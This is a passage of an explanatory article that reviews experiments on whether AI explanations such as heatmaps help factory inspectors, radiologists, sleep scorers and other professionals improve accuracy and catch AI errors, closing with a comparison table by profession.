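A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people using an AI with explanations did better than people working without AI, but no better than people using an AI without explanations.

Recent medical research fits this pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only 8 of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 percent of the time unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and because the heatmap condition came last, practice could also explain it.

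An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyzes an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations did not significantly improve performance overall, but they raised it when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People's main weakness was accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases, so improving the average would have required better judgment about when to follow it.

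*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in tasks that included answering science questions, reading long texts and detecting deception. On questions where the AI was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 percent unaided to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, and an insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. The study can't show what the explanations contributed, because no group saw the two answers without them. It does show that people can match or beat an AI without becoming much better at catching its errors.

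The tone of an explanation may also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people given neutral explanations outperformed the AI about as often as people who saw only its prediction. People given explanations written to be either more or less persuasive outperformed it less often.

Some medical studies can't test whether explanations help people catch AI errors because they never show people a wrong output. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that future studies include different types of AI error.

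In their review, Fok and Weld argue that results are generally weak because explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the AI's answer, and most explanations don't. This is a plausible reason for the difference between factory workers and radiologists, but the two experiments also differed in several other ways.

### Ease of verification

Explanations seem most likely to help when a problem is hard to find but easy to recognise, like a missing component on a crowded circuit board. On a chest X-ray, a heatmap can direct the radiologist to a faint shadow, but the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion or normal tissue, and the AI may have misclassified it.

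Arousals in sleep recordings are hard to find and recognise. An explanation might show that pulse and breathing contributed most to a suggestion, but the scorer still has to interpret the pattern. Some scorers noticed that the AI relied on quite different data from what people normally use. An explanation based on such data may be accurate, but scorers can compare little of it with what they already know.

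The quality of the heatmaps may also have contributed to the difference. At Siemens, the score and heatmap came from the same comparison, whereas the X-ray score came from the neural network DenseNet121 and the heatmap from Grad-CAM. That combination did no better than random order in Jia and colleagues' audit of wafer maps, though it may work better on X-rays. Senoner and colleagues checked that two other methods produced similar heatmaps for the eight X-rays the AI had flagged. This makes the choice of Grad-CAM less of a concern, but the heatmaps from all three methods could be misleading in the same way.

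### A standard to compare with

The factory workers had a photograph of a faultless board beside every image, whereas the radiologists had only an enlarged view of the X-ray. No photograph can show what a particular patient's lungs would look like without a lesion. Both groups of factory workers had the photograph, so it can't explain the effect of heatmaps by itself. But it may have made the heatmaps more useful, because workers could compare the highlighted component with the same component on the faultless board.

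Heatmaps helped even untrained people in the online version of the factory experiment catch more of the AI's errors on circuit boards, while radiologists with more than a decade of experience showed no such gain on X-rays. The task therefore seems to matter more than whether the participants are professionals.

Experts don't agree on the correct answer for sleep recordings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.11 among the scorers and the original clinical labels. In quality control, 80 of the AI's 210 suggestions were wrong according to the clinical labels, and 137 were wrong according to the consensus.

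The choice of standard also determined whether the AI seemed to help. AI assistance raised the scorers' F1 from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the clinical labels, but not when measured against the consensus. The AI was trained on clinical labels of the same kind, so scorers may have picked up one clinic's habits rather than become more accurate. A plant could have the same problem with cosmetic defects. If inspectors disagree about which scratches are acceptable, the plant would need to settle that before it could count the AI's errors.

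### Unaided skill and experience

People who are bad at a task have more to gain from following an AI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment on detecting deception, a task people did poorly without explanations. All three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Kraft and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gaube and colleagues, who had doctors review X-rays. Less experienced doctors gained most from explained advice, while experts showed no significant benefit.

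The experiments by Senoner and colleagues fit this only roughly. When factory workers saw only the AI's score, their balanced accuracy was 7 percentage points below the AI's, and heatmaps raised it by 7.7 points. Radiologists were 3 points below and gained 4.7, but the online workers were 14 points below and gained only 6.3. The radiology experiment had no unaided group, so we don't know how well the radiologists would have done without the AI.

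People's skill without the AI may predict their accuracy with it better than it predicts their ability to catch its errors. A beginner can improve greatly by following an AI that is usually right. But to reject its wrong outputs, the beginner needs some knowledge that the AI lacks. Explanations that help weak inspectors score higher could therefore leave them unable to notice when the AI fails.

### The AI's accuracy and the kind of errors it makes

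The factory AI was right on 97.5 percent of images and the X-ray AI on 90 percent. This affects how much each kind of mistake contributes to overall accuracy. Heatmaps lowered the radiologists' wrong override rate by 9.7 percentage points and their correct override rate by 6.9. If those changes stayed the same with a different AI, the effect on accuracy would be:

change in accuracy = AI accuracy × 9.7 − (1 − AI accuracy) × 6.9

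Heatmaps raise radiologists' scores whenever the AI is right more than about 42 percent of the time. Radiologists could therefore score higher with heatmaps than without them even if the AI were much less accurate and the heatmaps caused them to catch fewer of its errors.

How obvious the errors are probably matters more. Even without heatmaps, factory workers caught 86 percent of their AI's errors, while radiologists caught only 58 percent of theirs. Dust or a reflection could mislead the factory AI, and a worker can recognise dust. An AI trained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays may be more likely to fail on images that are also difficult for people. If so, better AI will leave people with fewer errors to catch, but those errors will be harder to notice.

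### The cost of each kind of error

Missing a lesion can cost a patient's life, while a false alarm usually leads to a further scan. A radiologist should therefore report a lesion even when it is fairly unlikely. If the aim is to keep the expected cost as low as possible, the threshold is:

report a lesion if its probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for dismissing a flag is a 10 percent probability of a lesion. The AI flagged eight X-rays in the experiment, and five of them (63 percent) showed a lesion. To reduce that probability from 63 to below 10 percent, a radiologist would need evidence at least 15 times as likely on an X-ray without a lesion as on one with a lesion. If both errors were equally bad, evidence 1.7 times as likely would be enough.

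The radiologists didn't know how often the AI's flags were right, so they can't have made this exact calculation. But they behaved cautiously, detecting more lesions than the AI and reporting many that weren't there, which helps explain why they accepted so many false alarms. They would need strong evidence to dismiss a flag, and a heatmap highlighting an ambiguous shadow won't provide it.

In a factory, missing a defect is also usually worse than scrapping a good part, but the difference may be much smaller than in radiology. Because a missed defect in a brake part can be dangerous, brake inspectors may respond to heatmaps more like radiologists than like chocolate inspectors, and accepting some false alarms may be the right decision for them.

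### Effort and time pressure

Checking also takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's own chance − effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

If the reward and the penalty are each worth 1 and the effort counts as 0.2 on the same scale, an inspector who would be right 90 percent of the time will accept an AI that is right at least 80 percent of the time. An explanation that reduces the effort to 0.05 raises that minimum to 87.5 percent. An explanation that takes longer to read than the product takes to inspect would lower it.

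Holstein and colleagues tested incentives with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. Overreliance fell in a group that earned a bonus for solving an image correctly on their own when the AI wasn't confident. A fixed bonus for every image encouraged people to pursue the bonus rather than make good decisions. Incentives can therefore change how often people accept wrong outputs even if the explanation stays the same.

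Effort probably affected the sleep scorers most, because they had to search hours of recordings. One of them eventually looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished a recording in five minutes. This scorer's count was the most accurate in that condition when compared with the clinical labels, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. This shortcut would fail whenever the AI missed many arousals.

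Time pressure is less likely to explain the difference between factory workers and radiologists, because both groups typically finished with time to spare. The factory workers had about 10 seconds per board and typically took 5, while the radiologists had 42 seconds per X-ray and typically took 10 or 11. Heatmaps didn't significantly change either group's speed. Radiologists with a full day's work to finish might still behave differently.

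### Comparison by profession

The table includes experiments that compared people who received more explanation with people who received less. Differences in the last column are hard to interpret when the AI made few errors or the researchers didn't score those errors separately.

| Who took part | Task | Comparison | Effect on accuracy | Effect on error catching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Find defects on circuit boards | AI score with or without heatmap | Balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3% | Share of errors caught rose from 86.4% to 96.9% |
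| Radiologists | Find lesions on chest X-rays | AI score with or without heatmap | Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% | Share caught fell from 57.7% to 50.8%, possibly by chance |
| Neurosurgeons | Read brain scans | AI prediction with or without heatmap | 87.7% and 88.5%, no significant gain | Averages don't show it |
| Hospital clinicians | Diagnose patients | Unbiased AI with or without explanation | Rose by 1.5 points | Average doesn't show it |
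| Sleep scorers | Mark arousals in overnight recordings | AI suggestions with or without explanation | Better relative to the AI in quality control, no clear gain from the start | No separate result, but scorers accepted many false suggestions |
| Fraud analysts | Review online purchases | AI score with or without explanation | Gain with half the purchases fraudulent, none found at a realistic rate | Often no clear verdict to overrule |
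| Engineers | Check image alignment for surgery | AI verdict with or without explanation | 71% without, 68% with | Modest gains on some errors, based on 30 decisions per condition |
| Mostly students | Find faulty chocolate bars | AI verdict with or without box | Rose from 75.7% to 87.5% in the second experiment | About 74% without and 71% with, no clear change |
| Engineering students | Judge the condition of hydraulic parts | AI estimate with or without weights and rules | No significant change | No significant change, but few errors per person |
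| Nuclear crews | Run or supervise a simulated plant | More or less automation transparency | Better task performance with component automation, no gain with procedure automation | Not scored |
| Air traffic controllers | Keep aircraft apart | AI advice with more or less information | Not scored, and no overall effect on agreement | Not scored |
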